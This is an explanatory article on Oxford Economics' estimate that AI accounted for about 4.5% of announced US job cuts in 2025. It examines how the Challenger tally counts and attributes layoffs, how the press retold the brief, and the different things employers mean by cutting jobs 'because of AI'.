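# Oxford Economics' estimate of AI's share of US job cuts in 2025

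## What the January 2026 brief said

US employers cited artificial intelligence as the reason for almost 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025, about 4.5% of the total. The estimate became widely known through *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy*, a research briefing that the British forecasting firm Oxford Economics published on 7 January 2026. The firm asked whether AI is already eliminating jobs or whether people overstate the threat. It concluded, roughly, that AI has probably eliminated some jobs in the sectors most exposed to it, but that the effect is still too small to matter much for the economy as a whole.

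The 4.5% was one piece of evidence for that answer. Oxford Economics did no layoff survey of its own and took the count from the December edition of the *Challenger Report* (2025), a monthly tally that the US company Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles from employers' announcements.

Oxford Economics began in 1981 as a commercial venture with Oxford University's business college. It now has more than 450 economists and analysts, and its clients include governments, central banks and companies. Its global macro team produced the brief. The economist reporters quote on it is Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, who joined in 2014 after seven years at the Bank of England and more than six at the consultancy Capital Economics. His job helps explain the brief's focus, because a macro forecaster wants to know whether enough firms replaced staff with chatbots or similar tools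 to move the unemployment rate, and has little interest in whether one particular call centre did.

The firm's website has a short public summary of the brief, but the full text requires registration, according to Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report*. The summary contains no layoff figures, only the remark that other causes of layoffs "are far more commonly cited". The widely reported figures, and most of the quotations, therefore come from press accounts of the full text.

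### The figures and where they came from

The two fullest of those accounts are Lichtenberg's (2026) *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, which Fortune published the day the brief came out, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*. They agree on the numbers, nearly all of which exactly match figures in the Challenger tally.

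| | The brief, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported it | Challenger, Gray & Christmas, January to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts with AI as the stated reason | almost 55,000 | 54,694 |
| Portion of all such cuts since 2023 | more than 75% | 54,694 of 71,683 |
| Cuts put down to market and economic conditions | 245,000 | 245,086 |
| AI's share of all announced cuts | about 4.5% | 54,694 of 1,170,821 |

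The figures are slightly off only in the last row, where the division gives closer to 4.7%. The 75% reflects a surge, but the comparison covers less than three years because the tally did not list AI separately before 2023.

The brief also cited a figure from outside the tally, the 1.5 million to 1.8 million US workers who lose their jobs in a typical month. By comparison, the firm wrote, AI-related losses were "still relatively limited".

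Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) gave the full-year count the day after the brief appeared. Employers had blamed AI for only 142 job cuts in December, which brought the year's AI total to 54,836 out of 1,206,374 cuts. The 11-month and 12-month AI figures both round to 55,000, and some later articles give the number for "2025" without saying which period they mean.

The tally comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, not a statistical agency. Employers buy outplacement for the people they dismiss, who get coaching, help with applications, and a plan for the next job. According to the company's *About us* page, James E. Challenger lost his job in 1961, found little help for people in his position, and in 1966 founded the first outplacement firm in the United States. The company also sells executive coaching. Lichtenberg's article describes it as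 a recruiting firm, which isn't quite its business. Its annual totals of announced cuts go back to 1989, and reporters and economists use them heavily because they come out quickly and, unlike the official figures on layoffs, include reasons for the cuts.

### Cuts, layoffs and notices

Press accounts of the brief use "job cuts", "layoffs" and "job losses" interchangeably, although the terms mean different things. Much of the confusion about the 4.5% figure comes from this.

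An *announced job cut* is a position that an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has lost a job yet. Carrying out the cuts can take years. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*).

A *layoff* occurs when an employer ends or suspends someone's job for reasons other than that person's conduct. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a monthly estimate for a broader category, *layoffs and discharges*. Under its *Data Definitions*, this category covers every involuntary separation that the employer initiates, including firings for cause and the end of seasonal jobs.

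An *AI-attributed cut* is an announced job cut that the Challenger tally lists under the reason "Artificial Intelligence", whether or not AI could do the work or ever did. The brief's 4.5% is an *AI share*, which is the number of these cuts divided by all announced job cuts in the same period.

A *WARN notice* is the advance warning of a large layoff or closure that the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires many employers to give. Employers with 100 or more employees must generally give 60 days' written notice when a closing or mass layoff affects at least 50 people at a single site, according to the Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. Federal, state and local governments are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*.

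That exemption matters for 2025 because the largest single item in that year's tally was *DOGE cuts*. These are job cuts attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the drive to shrink the US federal workforce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas put them at 293,753 through November, counting federal staff and contractors, with another 20,976 at private and non-profit organisations that had lost federal funding. No WARN notice was required for the federal employees in that total.

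### The conclusion Oxford Economics drew

The brief's main claim was that firms "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". Oxford Economics acknowledged anecdotes of lost jobs and said more companies were blaming AI than before, but it doubted that AI would raise unemployment rates substantially over the next few years.

Oxford Economics argued that if AI were replacing many office workers, employers would have cited it for more than the 55,000 job cuts in the Challenger data. The firm suspected that even this figure was too high, since investors respond better to AI than to weak demand as an explanation for cuts. It also noted that productivity growth had not generally picked up, and it attributed graduate unemployment mostly to the business cycle and a growing supply of graduates.

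The brief also described how AI might reduce headcount without doing anybody's work. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis had found larger rises in unemployment in sectors that reported more use of AI. The firm did not dispute this, but suggested that companies in those sectors have the most to gain from trying the technology and may fund their trials partly by cutting wage bills. ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI* quotes the firm as saying that a causal link of this kind "doesn't necessarily mean AI has replaced workers". The distinction matters for forecasting because a company can reverse a budget decision more easily than it can reverse automation.

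Several further points in the brief, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East relays, concern why the change might be slow:

- Klarna, a payments company, had cut 700 jobs in connection with AI. Its chief executive said it planned to reverse some of those cuts after the quality of customer service suffered.
- US surveys suggested that AI adoption at large firms had levelled off or even fallen, and large firms are where displacement is likeliest.
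- Time saved on one task does not automatically become output for the whole firm. Work passes through many stages, a faster stage just piles up work in front of a slower one, and reorganising the whole sequence has historically taken years.
- Some gains cancel out. If AI lets jobseekers send more applications and lets employers screen them faster, the result may be a larger heap of badly matched applications.

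These points vary in strength as evidence. Klarna is one company, and it reversed only some of its cuts. The adoption surveys described conditions in 2025 and could soon be out of date. The argument about stages of production is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how good the AI is at any one task, but it only gives a reason to expect displacement to be delayed.

Oxford Economics held to its longer-term view that AI could displace a significant number of workers in some sectors, and it said that disruption could rise quickly if the technology improved and many firms adopted it. It treated this as a risk, meaning a possible outcome that it left out of its central forecast, which shows the path it thinks most likely. In the brief's closing line, which TechRadar's *Could AI be a scapegoat in layoffs?* reproduces, the firm said it saw no "compelling evidence to make substantial upward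 adjustment" to its near-term forecasts for productivity or unemployment.

Oxford Economics kept to this position in the spring. Its *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), dated 19 March, called mass AI-driven job destruction "improbable", while allowing that AI might prove better at automating jobs than earlier technologies. A companion page of the same date, Oxford Economics' *AI dystopia isn't just around the corner* (2026), again described the job losses attributed to AI as minimal compared with the ordinary fluctuations of the labour market. The tally has grown considerably since then, and employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Challenger figures by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

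### How the press retold it

The phrase most often attached to the brief, "corporate fiction", comes from Fortune, which used it in the headline of Lichtenberg's article and added that the fiction was "masking a darker reality". Oxford Economics' own language was milder. It suspected "some firms" of "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story", without saying how many. Fortune came close to presenting that suspicion as a conclusion about AI layoffs in general.

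IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics* then credited the phrase "corporate fiction" to the economists themselves. The same article gave the wrong title for the brief and printed two incompatible sets of figures in consecutive paragraphs (nearly 55,000 cuts and 4.5%, then 50,000 and 4.9%). One of its subheadings quoted the brief's central sentence without the word "don't", so it read as a claim that AI was replacing workers on a significant scale.

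The 4.5% is AI's share of the job cuts that employers announced and the tally recorded, about 1.17 million over 11 months. By the brief's own figure, more Americans than that lose their jobs in a typical month. A more common mistake is to call the 4.5% a share of all job losses. TechRadar wrote that AI accounted for about one in 20 US job losses, and Greenberg, in *Are AI-related Enterprise Layoffs Being Overblown?*, wrote of 4.5% of "all job losses".

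ITPro and Greenberg also reported that most of the remaining cuts were due to the economy. Market and economic conditions accounted for about 21% of the total, making them the largest reason after DOGE, which neither article mentions, nor does Lichtenberg's. A reader of these articles would think the economy was the main reason given for cuts in 2025 that weren't attributed to AI, when the most common reason was the federal government's decision to employ fewer people.

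NewsNation's *AI isn't behind most layoffs* was better. It described the 55,000 as "announced layoff plans", gave the total they were part of, and listed restructuring (11%) and cost-cutting (7%) as well as market conditions, though it too left out DOGE.

By February the brief had become a standard citation for "AI washing", the practice of blaming AI for a layoff when other causes were decisive. Fortune (2026) wrote that the brief backed up concerns about the practice, and cited the 4.5% figure as support. May and his colleagues suspected that some firms were doing this, but the percentage isn't evidence of it, because it would be the same whether employers' attributions to AI were all honest or all false. Employers could have AI-washed at most 54,694 of the cuts in the tally for the first 11 months of 2025, which is the total it attributed to AI.

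## What counts as an announced job cut

The 1.17 million job cuts behind the 4.5% figure are positions that employers said they planned to eliminate or, in some cases, had already eliminated. Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not count people leaving their jobs, so its totals can differ widely from the number of people who lost work.

### How a plan enters the tally

The firm doesn't appear to have published a full account of its method. Its monthly reports have no methods section, only a few short notes among the tables, so outsiders have to infer most of the procedure from the results.

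In rough outline, an employer makes a plan to cut jobs public, such as in an earnings release, a memo that reaches the press, or a WARN notice. Staff at Challenger, Gray & Christmas then assign it a number of job cuts and file it under a month, an industry, a state and a reason. They publish the totals early the next month. The October 2025 figures, in *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025), came out on 6 November.

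The firm counted 153,074 cuts in October, from nearly 450 plans. September had just under 400 plans. March had only about 350 but the year's highest total, 275,240 cuts, because the federal government was cutting staff. The average plan therefore covered about 340 jobs in October, 135 in September and almost 800 in March. A few very large announcements can account for much of a month's total. Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) named three employers in the October count: UPS with 48,000 cuts, Amazon with 14,000 and Target with 1,800. Together they would make up more than 40% of that count.

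Outside descriptions of the firm's sources disagree. A blogger at Statistical Ideas phoned the firm in 2014 and got the impression that its staff gather company news and arrange it in tables, without correcting for the kinds of employer that the news tends to miss. CME Group (2025), an exchange operator that summarises the tally each month on its website, says the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, which would mean WARN notices. Those can't be the only source, because the tally includes the DOGE cuts to federal staff, which required no WARN notices. The same page calls the tally "basically a rehash" of the weekly figures on new claims for unemployment benefit. This is wrong, because the tally counts announced cuts, while people file those claims after they lose a job. Most likely the firm combines press reports, company statements and state notices, in proportions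 that it hasn't disclosed.

The firm counts job cuts in the month they are announced. In January 2026, for example, it counted 108,435 cuts. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, reproduces a statement by Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, that most of those plans dated from the end of 2025. Employers also consider publicity when choosing the month. In the fourth quarter, they announced an average of 74,733 cuts a month between 2003 and 2013, but only 42,927 in the following decade. Challenger attributes the drop to social media, which he says made layoffs just before the holidays look especially cruel. He may be right, but the earlier period also includes the 2008 recession. The firm doesn't adjust its figures for the season, so comparing one month with the next can mislead.

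The location assigned to a cut is defined even more loosely. According to a note in the tables, the firm uses "the location of the layoff or corporate headquarters", whichever the announcement mentions. Through October 2025 the District of Columbia had 303,778 cuts, close to the 307,638 for the whole government sector, although most federal employees work elsewhere in the country. Washington state had 40,108 cuts in October alone, far more than the 14,000 at Seattle-based Amazon. The report doesn't name the employers behind the cuts, so a reader can't tell which ones made the rest.

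### Positions and people

The tally counts positions, and a position can be cut without putting anyone out of work. According to CME Group, an announced cut may be a job somebody holds, an opening the employer will no longer fill, or planned hiring that it has called off. In its summary of the July 2025 figures, CME Group expected some of that month's planned cuts to be vacancies. The firm that compiles the tally also notes in its tables that some reductions are workers who will take early retirement or other special terms to leave.

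Suppose a company announces that it will eliminate 100 positions. It closes 40 vacancies, 35 people accept a buyout, and it dismisses the remaining 25. The tally gains 100 cuts and the company has dismissed 25 people. Nothing in the published figures would distinguish it from a company that dismissed all 100. The tables do have a line for voluntary severance and buyouts, but it held only 18 cuts in October 2025, a month whose largest plan consisted mostly of attrition and buyouts. (Attrition means that workers leave of their own accord and the employer doesn't replace them.)

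The count may also include jobs outside the United States. The firm says it counts cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which specifies where the employer is but not where the jobs are. Companies often announce a single number for a worldwide reduction, and the firm has no published rule for removing the foreign jobs.

These ambiguities mostly make the tally overstate US dismissals, but it also misses some. CME Group points out that it leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a long period. Most small businesses that cut jobs, such as a dentist's office that lets two receptionists go, won't make the news or have to file a notice.

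### UPS and the jobs that appear twice

On 28 October 2025 the parcel carrier UPS disclosed about 48,000 job cuts, which Newsday reported alongside the company's third-quarter results. Some 34,000 were operational positions, including drivers and package handlers, and 14,000 were in management. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted the cuts in its October total. But UPS said it had cut the 34,000 operational positions during the first nine months of the year, before the announcement. PortCalls' *UPS cuts 34K jobs in 2025, cites driver buyouts* (2025) reports that 90% of the full-time drivers who took a buyout had left by the end of August.

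UPS doesn't seem to have dismissed most of these workers. Fortune (2025) reported that the operational cuts came largely through attrition and targeted buyouts, and that most were part-time roles. The tally counts a part-time job as one cut, the same as a full-time job.

In a quarterly filing, UPS (2025) describes a programme called "Fit to Serve", which it began in 2023 to eliminate approximately 14,000 positions. The matching number suggests that these are the same 14,000 management cuts. If so, many of them date from earlier years. The programme cost UPS $157 million in the first nine months of 2024 but only $47 million in the same months of 2025. UPS describes such costs as mainly severance pay and consultants' fees.

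The October figure of 34,000 operational cuts includes the 20,000 job cuts that UPS announced in April 2025, which Ivanova (2025) reported in *UPS ditched Amazon to be more profitable*. Bloomberg's *UPS Jumps After Sweeping Job Cuts Push Profit Above Estimates* (2025) described the 34,000 as a 70% increase on the company's previous target, which works out to the 20,000 announced in April.

The firm almost certainly counted those 20,000 jobs twice. It appears to file UPS under Warehousing, since the Transportation category had only 215 cuts in October. Warehousing had 22,050 cuts in April, according to CME Group's summary for that month, and 47,878 in October, but averaged about 2,600 in the other eight months from January to October. Each spike is close to the size of the UPS announcement in the same month. If the firm had subtracted the April jobs from UPS's October announcement, other warehousing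 companies would have had to announce almost 20,000 cuts that month to reach the published total. In September, the entire industry had announced 984.

The October figure for Warehousing is 122 short of 48,000, so the firm must have reduced the UPS number slightly or counted part of it elsewhere. It also seems to have assigned nearly all of the cuts to Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, although UPS drivers work all over the country. Georgia's total for October was 46,710, more than in the previous nine months combined.

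Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) reports 105,441 cuts for April, and the 20,000 duplicated jobs make up about a fifth of them. The whole AI category held only 17,375 cuts before October, so the April plan must be counted under another reason. Removing the 20,000 jobs from the 11-month total would raise the brief's 4.5% AI share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

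Amazon's announced cuts, unlike UPS's earlier ones, can be added together. Amazon announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, and Allwork.Space (2026) put the running total at more than 30,000. Whoever compiles the tally has to check whether each new number adds to the last one or replaces it. In January 2026, UPS said it would cut as many as 30,000 positions during the year. Bloomberg's *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push* (2026) treats these as additional to the 34,000. UPS again expected to rely largely on attrition and voluntary departures.

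Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, published their rules for avoiding counting a revised WARN notice as a new one, so outsiders can see what the rules miss. Where a state didn't label its revisions, they dropped any notice from a company that had filed another the day before, and any notice with exactly the same number of workers as an earlier one from the same site. Neither rule would have excluded UPS's second figure, which was larger and came six months later.

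### Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030

Most of the cuts UPS announced had already happened, while almost all of the 20% to 30% reduction that the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced in November 2026 is still to come. Blumenfeld's Challenger report for that month gives no number of jobs for Procter & Gamble's reduction.

The firm nevertheless seems to have counted the whole plan at once. Consumer Products companies had 16,807 cuts in November 2026, up from 2,304 a year earlier and the most in any month since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, went from 1,380 cuts to 15,790. No other employer in the report seems an obvious source of both increases. If this explanation is right, the firm converted a percentage range into perhaps 15,000 jobs and assigned most or all of them to Ohio, although Procter & Gamble has factories in many states and countries.

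The range alone makes the count uncertain. If 15,000 jobs were the midpoint, a 25% reduction, the plan would range from 12,000 to 18,000 cuts. The firm has no published rule for choosing a figure within a range, or for handling phrases such as "as many as 30,000".

The 15,000 cuts were all counted at once and make up a fifth of the 75,321 cuts for November 2026. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, they would come to 300 or 400 a month. The firm reported in its headline that job cut plans had risen 71% from October. Without the 15,000, the rise would have been about 37%, and the total would have been lower than in November 2025 instead of higher.

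Procter & Gamble may also drop its plan if a new chief executive opposes it or higher sales make it unnecessary, and some of the workers will retire before 2030 anyway. The tally probably won't change if the company drops the plan. The monthly totals for January to October 2025 are identical in the October report and in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), published two months later, and Blumenfeld still used the same 11-month total in December 2026. Yet employers announced more than a thousand plans in those months and very likely cancelled some of them. The January 2026 report does contain a correction, but it is to a percentage that the firm had calculated from the wrong 2024 total.

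### Whether announced cuts happen

Nobody seems to have measured what fraction of the cuts in the tally actually happen. The best-known claim that many never do comes from Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School. He told Fortune that he had seen research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announce to lift their share price and then don't make. Lichtenberg and Fortune (2026) both report his remarks, but neither names a study.

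According to Cappelli, share prices stopped rising on layoff announcements a few decades ago, once investors noticed that companies weren't following through. Companies now have even less to gain from fake announcements. Goldman Sachs analysts found in late 2025 that investors were treating layoff announcements as a bad sign for a company's prospects (Fortune, 2025). Fake announcements on a large scale therefore seem unlikely, although companies can still abandon layoffs they sincerely planned.

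The evidence on WARN notices is much better. Krolikowski and Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, collected almost 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers, with the earliest from 1990. Nearly two-thirds of the notices from before 2020 gave 40 to 80 days' warning. If employers generally carry out the layoffs they announce, official measures of job loss should worsen about two months after notices rise.

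Krolikowski and Lunsford compared states month by month, allowing for recent trends in unemployment claims, unemployment and employment. They found that when layoff notices covered an extra 1,000 workers in a state, employment growth over the next two months was lower by about 2,100 jobs. That is large compared with the average monthly change in a state's private employment, a gain of about 2,600. New claims for unemployment benefit rose by about 270 the following month, which is small beside a monthly average of 10,000. Many dismissed workers never claim, and most layoffs happen more than a month after the notice, so the 270 doesn't measure how many of the 1,000 lost their jobs.

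At the national level, the researchers compared their measure of notices with the BLS estimate of layoffs and discharges. The correlation was 0.81 for establishments with at least 50 employees and 0.38 for smaller ones, as expected, since the law is aimed at large employers. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two series move together perfectly.) In the 2008 recession, notices jumped in October, two months before official layoffs did. Adding notices to a standard forecasting model also reduced its errors in predicting the unemployment rate between 2008 and 2019, by up to 6% for forecasts nine months or more ahead. The main findings held up in the journal version, *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2024).

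During the pandemic, however, most notices in 2020 and 2021 gave about zero days' warning because employers hadn't seen the shock coming.

Krolikowski and Lunsford tried to find out how often employers fail to follow through, which the law allows. They searched for press coverage of the mass layoffs in Ohio's 2018 notices and found none for many of them. Those layoffs may never have taken place, or reporters may not have covered them, so the search was inconclusive. Krolikowski and Lunsford doubt that employers file notices lightly, because a notice is a sign of trouble and the most productive workers may leave first. But a cautious employer might well file a notice for a layoff it isn't sure about. If it gives too little warning, it can owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, while if it warns workers and then keeps them, it owes nothing under the act.

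These results apply only partly to the Challenger tally. A WARN notice must include a site, an expected date and a number of workers. Procter & Gamble's plan, as the firm reported it, included none of these, and a goal for 2030 is surely easier to abandon than a layoff due in 60 days.

The one direct test of the tally comes from Econbrowser, which adjusted the firm's quarterly totals for seasonal patterns, left out the pandemic, and ran a Granger causality test against the BLS layoffs. Despite its name, such a test shows only whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the other's own past values can do. The result was significant at the 1% level, meaning that such a strong relationship would appear less than 1% of the time if announcements had no predictive value. In 2014, Statistical Ideas had concluded from charts that the tally gave no useful early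 warning and that weekly unemployment claims did better. But those charts smoothed the announcements over four quarters, which tends to hide the turning points the analysis was meant to find. The formal test deserves more weight, though Econbrowser doesn't estimate how many layoffs follow a given number of announced cuts.

Even a strong predictive relationship doesn't show that employers carry out their plans. If they always dropped half of the cuts they announced, announcements would still rise and fall before layoffs did. The tally could therefore predict whether layoffs will rise or fall without accurately counting them.

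Cancelled plans change AI's share of job cuts only if employers cancel AI-attributed cuts more or less often than others. If employers announce 1,000 cuts, attribute 50 of them to AI, and carry out 80% of both kinds, the AI share of completed cuts is still 5%. If they carry out 80% of the others but only half of the AI cuts, it falls to about 3%. Neither the WARN study nor the Econbrowser test separates cuts by reason, so neither shows which case is closer to the truth.

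## What it means to attribute a cut to AI

The Challenger tally records the reasons employers give, so its AI count is "not an independent measure of what drove each cut", as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. The brief's 4.5% is based on 54,694 cuts attributed to AI, so its meaning depends on what employers mean when they blame AI. They can mean at least five things, only one of which is that their own software has taken over the work.

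### The reason codes

The firm first used the AI code in its report for May 2023, a spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider (2023). The code covered 3,900 of that month's 80,089 cuts, all of them at tech companies, according to a CNN article excerpted on the page for Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023). AI's share that month, 4.9%, was about the same as its share in 2025, but the month was exceptional. The 2025 AI count was more than 12 times the 2023 count, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*, so the 2023 count must have been under 4,600, and most of it came from May.

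In its table for 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas used 28 reasons. These are the largest, along with a few smaller ones that matter for interpreting the AI figure:

| Reason | Cuts in 2025 | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE Actions | 293,753 | a government decision |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 253,206 | pressure from outside |
| Closing | 191,480 | what the employer did |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | what the employer did |
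| Cost-Cutting | 81,392 | what the employer wanted |
| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 | a technology |
| No Reason Provided | 21,918 | nothing |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | a technology |
| Voluntary Severance/Buyouts | 1,295 | how the workers left |

These labels can overlap, and the firm has published no rule for choosing among them. If a bank closes a call centre to save money because a chatbot can answer most of the calls, "Closing", "Cost-Cutting", "Restructuring" and "Artificial Intelligence" would all be accurate.

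"Technological Update (possibly AI)" is the category hardest to separate from AI. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) put it at 20,219 cuts through September, more than the 17,375 then attributed to AI. The category gained no cuts in the last three months of the year, while the AI count more than tripled. Employers probably began to mention AI by name, or the firm's staff began to file such cuts differently, since it is hard to believe that US employers stopped all other kinds of automation in October. Moving the whole category into AI would raise the 2025 AI count by 37%, though presumably some of those cuts involved older kinds of automation.

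"No Reason Provided" accounts for less than 2% of the year's cuts, which is surprisingly little. In November and December the firm found a reason for all of the almost 107,000 cuts. Companies rarely explain cuts so fully, so the firm's staff probably use broader labels, such as "Restructuring", when an employer's explanation is vague. Some cuts under those labels may involve AI that the employer never mentioned.

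### One reason for each cut

The 28 figures for 2025 add up to exactly 1,206,374, the total number of cuts for the year. The 17 reasons used in October 2025 also add up to that month's total. The firm must therefore count each cut under a single reason, because counting a cut under two would push the sum above the total. It is unclear from the sums whether the firm can split one employer's plan between reasons, for example by filing 600 of 1,000 cuts under AI and 400 under "Restructuring".

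This rule works badly for decisions with several causes. Imagine a software company that loses a large customer just as a new coding tool lets each of its programmers do more. It cuts 100 jobs, but would have cut only 60 without the tool. AI therefore added 40 cuts, but if the company reports them all as a single plan, the tally will include either all 100 under AI or none.

Sometimes no split is correct. If the company would have cut nobody unless both the lost customer and the tool were factors, each was necessary for all 100 cuts. A table that has to add up to the total can't show that. Some plans are large, so such errors might not even roughly cancel out.

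The UPS cuts are a real example. In its October 2025 commentary, Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked the jump in Warehousing cuts, nearly all of which seem to have come from UPS, to "ongoing overcapacity and automation-driven restructuring". But it filed no cuts under "Technological Update" that month. It can't have filed the UPS cuts under AI either, since CBS News reports that about 51,000 of the year's AI cuts were in tech, leaving only about 4,000 for all other industries. The only October reason large enough to include UPS's plan of 48,000 cuts was "Cost-Cutting", with 50,437. If the firm filed the whole plan under one reason, it was that one, and the table of reasons doesn't show the automation mentioned in the commentary.

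### Five meanings of "because of AI"

When an employer says that it cut jobs because of AI, it may mean any of the following:

1. Software now does the work that the employees did.
2. Managers expect software to do the work, but it isn't doing it yet.
3. The employer is cutting wages to pay for AI, such as data centres or AI specialists.
4. AI has taken the employer's customers.
5. The employer mentions AI, but AI made no difference to the decision.

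These cases would look very different if all AI tools stopped working tomorrow. An employer that had replaced people with software would have to rehire or leave the work undone. One that had only expected to replace them would notice little at first, because the remaining staff would still be doing the work. One that had cut jobs to pay for data centres would be left with a bad investment, but no gap in the work its dismissed staff used to do. One that had lost customers to chatbots might get some of those customers back.

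Expectation may be the most common of the five. In Lichtenberg's Fortune article on the brief, the management professor Peter Cappelli advised people to read past the headlines of layoff announcements. He said companies actually write, "We expect that AI will cover this work." In November 2025, for example, the computer maker HP said it expected to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs worldwide as part of an effort to raise productivity with AI, according to CBS News. HP was forecasting what AI would let it do, and some of those jobs were presumably outside the United States. The tally's AI count grew by 6,280 that month, so if it included the top of HP's range, nearly all of November's AI cuts could have come from this one forecast.

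The chemical company Dow's layoffs are harder to classify. Dow tied 4,500 job cuts to a plan "utilizing AI and automation" to raise productivity, according to Carrier Management (2026). That phrase could refer to software already in use, software that Dow intended to buy, or ordinary industrial automation with AI as a small part of it.

Companies can cut jobs to pay for AI even when AI can't do the work of the people they lay off. When the social media company Pinterest announced in January 2026 that it would cut 15% of its workforce, a spokesperson told CBS News that its "AI-forward strategy" included hiring people with AI skills. Workday, which makes software for managing staff and finances, cut about 1,750 jobs in February 2025. Its chief executive described growing demand for AI as an opportunity and said the company needed to "better align" its resources with what customers wanted. Neither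 company said in these statements that software was taking over anyone's job.

Other employers mention AI in such general terms that the statement would be true whatever their reasons for the cuts. When the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor cut about 1,300 jobs, the head of their parent company wrote that "AI is changing the world". CBS News lists these among AI-related cuts. Fortune (2026) warned that companies may use "vague gestures" towards AI to justify layoffs. AI may still have played a part in such cuts, but a vague statement gives outsiders nothing to check.

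Some cases fit none of the five. The consulting firm Accenture laid off 11,000 workers in September 2025, and its chief executive told investors that those workers couldn't be retrained for an AI-driven workforce. She also said Accenture would increase its headcount over the following year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What Amazon's 14,000 job cuts say about a new era* (2025). Accenture was replacing workers with other workers because AI had changed which skills it wanted.

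The AI code doesn't separate these meanings, but Andy Challenger distinguishes some of them when he discusses the figures. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal (2026), he said companies were moving money to AI "at the expense of jobs", while the "actual replacing of roles" could be seen at tech companies, where AI can write code. A month later he said that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (CBS News, 2026). In the June 2026 report, Blumenfeld quotes him as saying that tech companies are restructuring around AI, automating roles and reallocating budgets, all as parts of the same trend.

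He made these remarks in 2026, but nothing suggests that the firm used a narrower definition in 2025. It seems to apply the code both to cuts that replace workers with AI and to cuts that pay for AI. It may also include cuts made because employers expect AI to replace workers, since employers often don't distinguish in their announcements between what AI does now and what they hope it will do. Cuts by companies that lost customers to AI could go under either "Artificial Intelligence" or "Demand Downturn". If an employer mentions AI only in passing, the firm's staff might leave the cut out of the AI count, but they have published no test for what counts as a passing mention.

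Surveys of employers can have the same problem. Investment bankers surveyed by Goldman Sachs, their own employer, reported that 11% of their corporate clients were actively laying people off because of AI. Among technology, media and telecommunications companies, about a third were reducing headcount for that reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*). These are shares of companies, so they can't be compared directly with the 4.5%, and the bankers could also have meant any of the five things by "because of AI".

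### Amazon's two explanations

In October 2025, Amazon's executives gave two different explanations for the same layoffs within two days. In June, chief executive Andy Jassy had already told staff that he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years, according to Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?*.

On 28 October, Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources at Amazon, told staff in a memo the company published that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. She first said the cuts would reduce bureaucracy, remove layers of management and shift resources to the company's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only near the end, when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She called it "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and said it enabled companies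 to innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be leaner, with fewer layers. She didn't claim that AI was doing, or would soon do, the work of the people in those 14,000 roles.

On Thursday, Jassy answered an analyst's question about headcount on the company's earnings call. He said the announcement was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He also denied that it was really about money. "It's culture," he said, explaining that a company that grows very fast ends up with too many people and too many layers. Amazon had 798,000 employees in December 2019 and about 1.55 million by the time of the layoffs, of whom 350,000 were in corporate jobs, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

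The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both executives said that Amazon had too many layers and that technological change made it important to be lean. Jassy repeated the second point later in the same call. They differed on whether to call AI a reason for the cuts. Galetti cited AI to explain why Amazon should reorganise even though business was good, while Jassy said that AI didn't drive the decision. Neither described the cuts as replacing people with software. Jassy's "not right now" also left room for AI to become the reason later.

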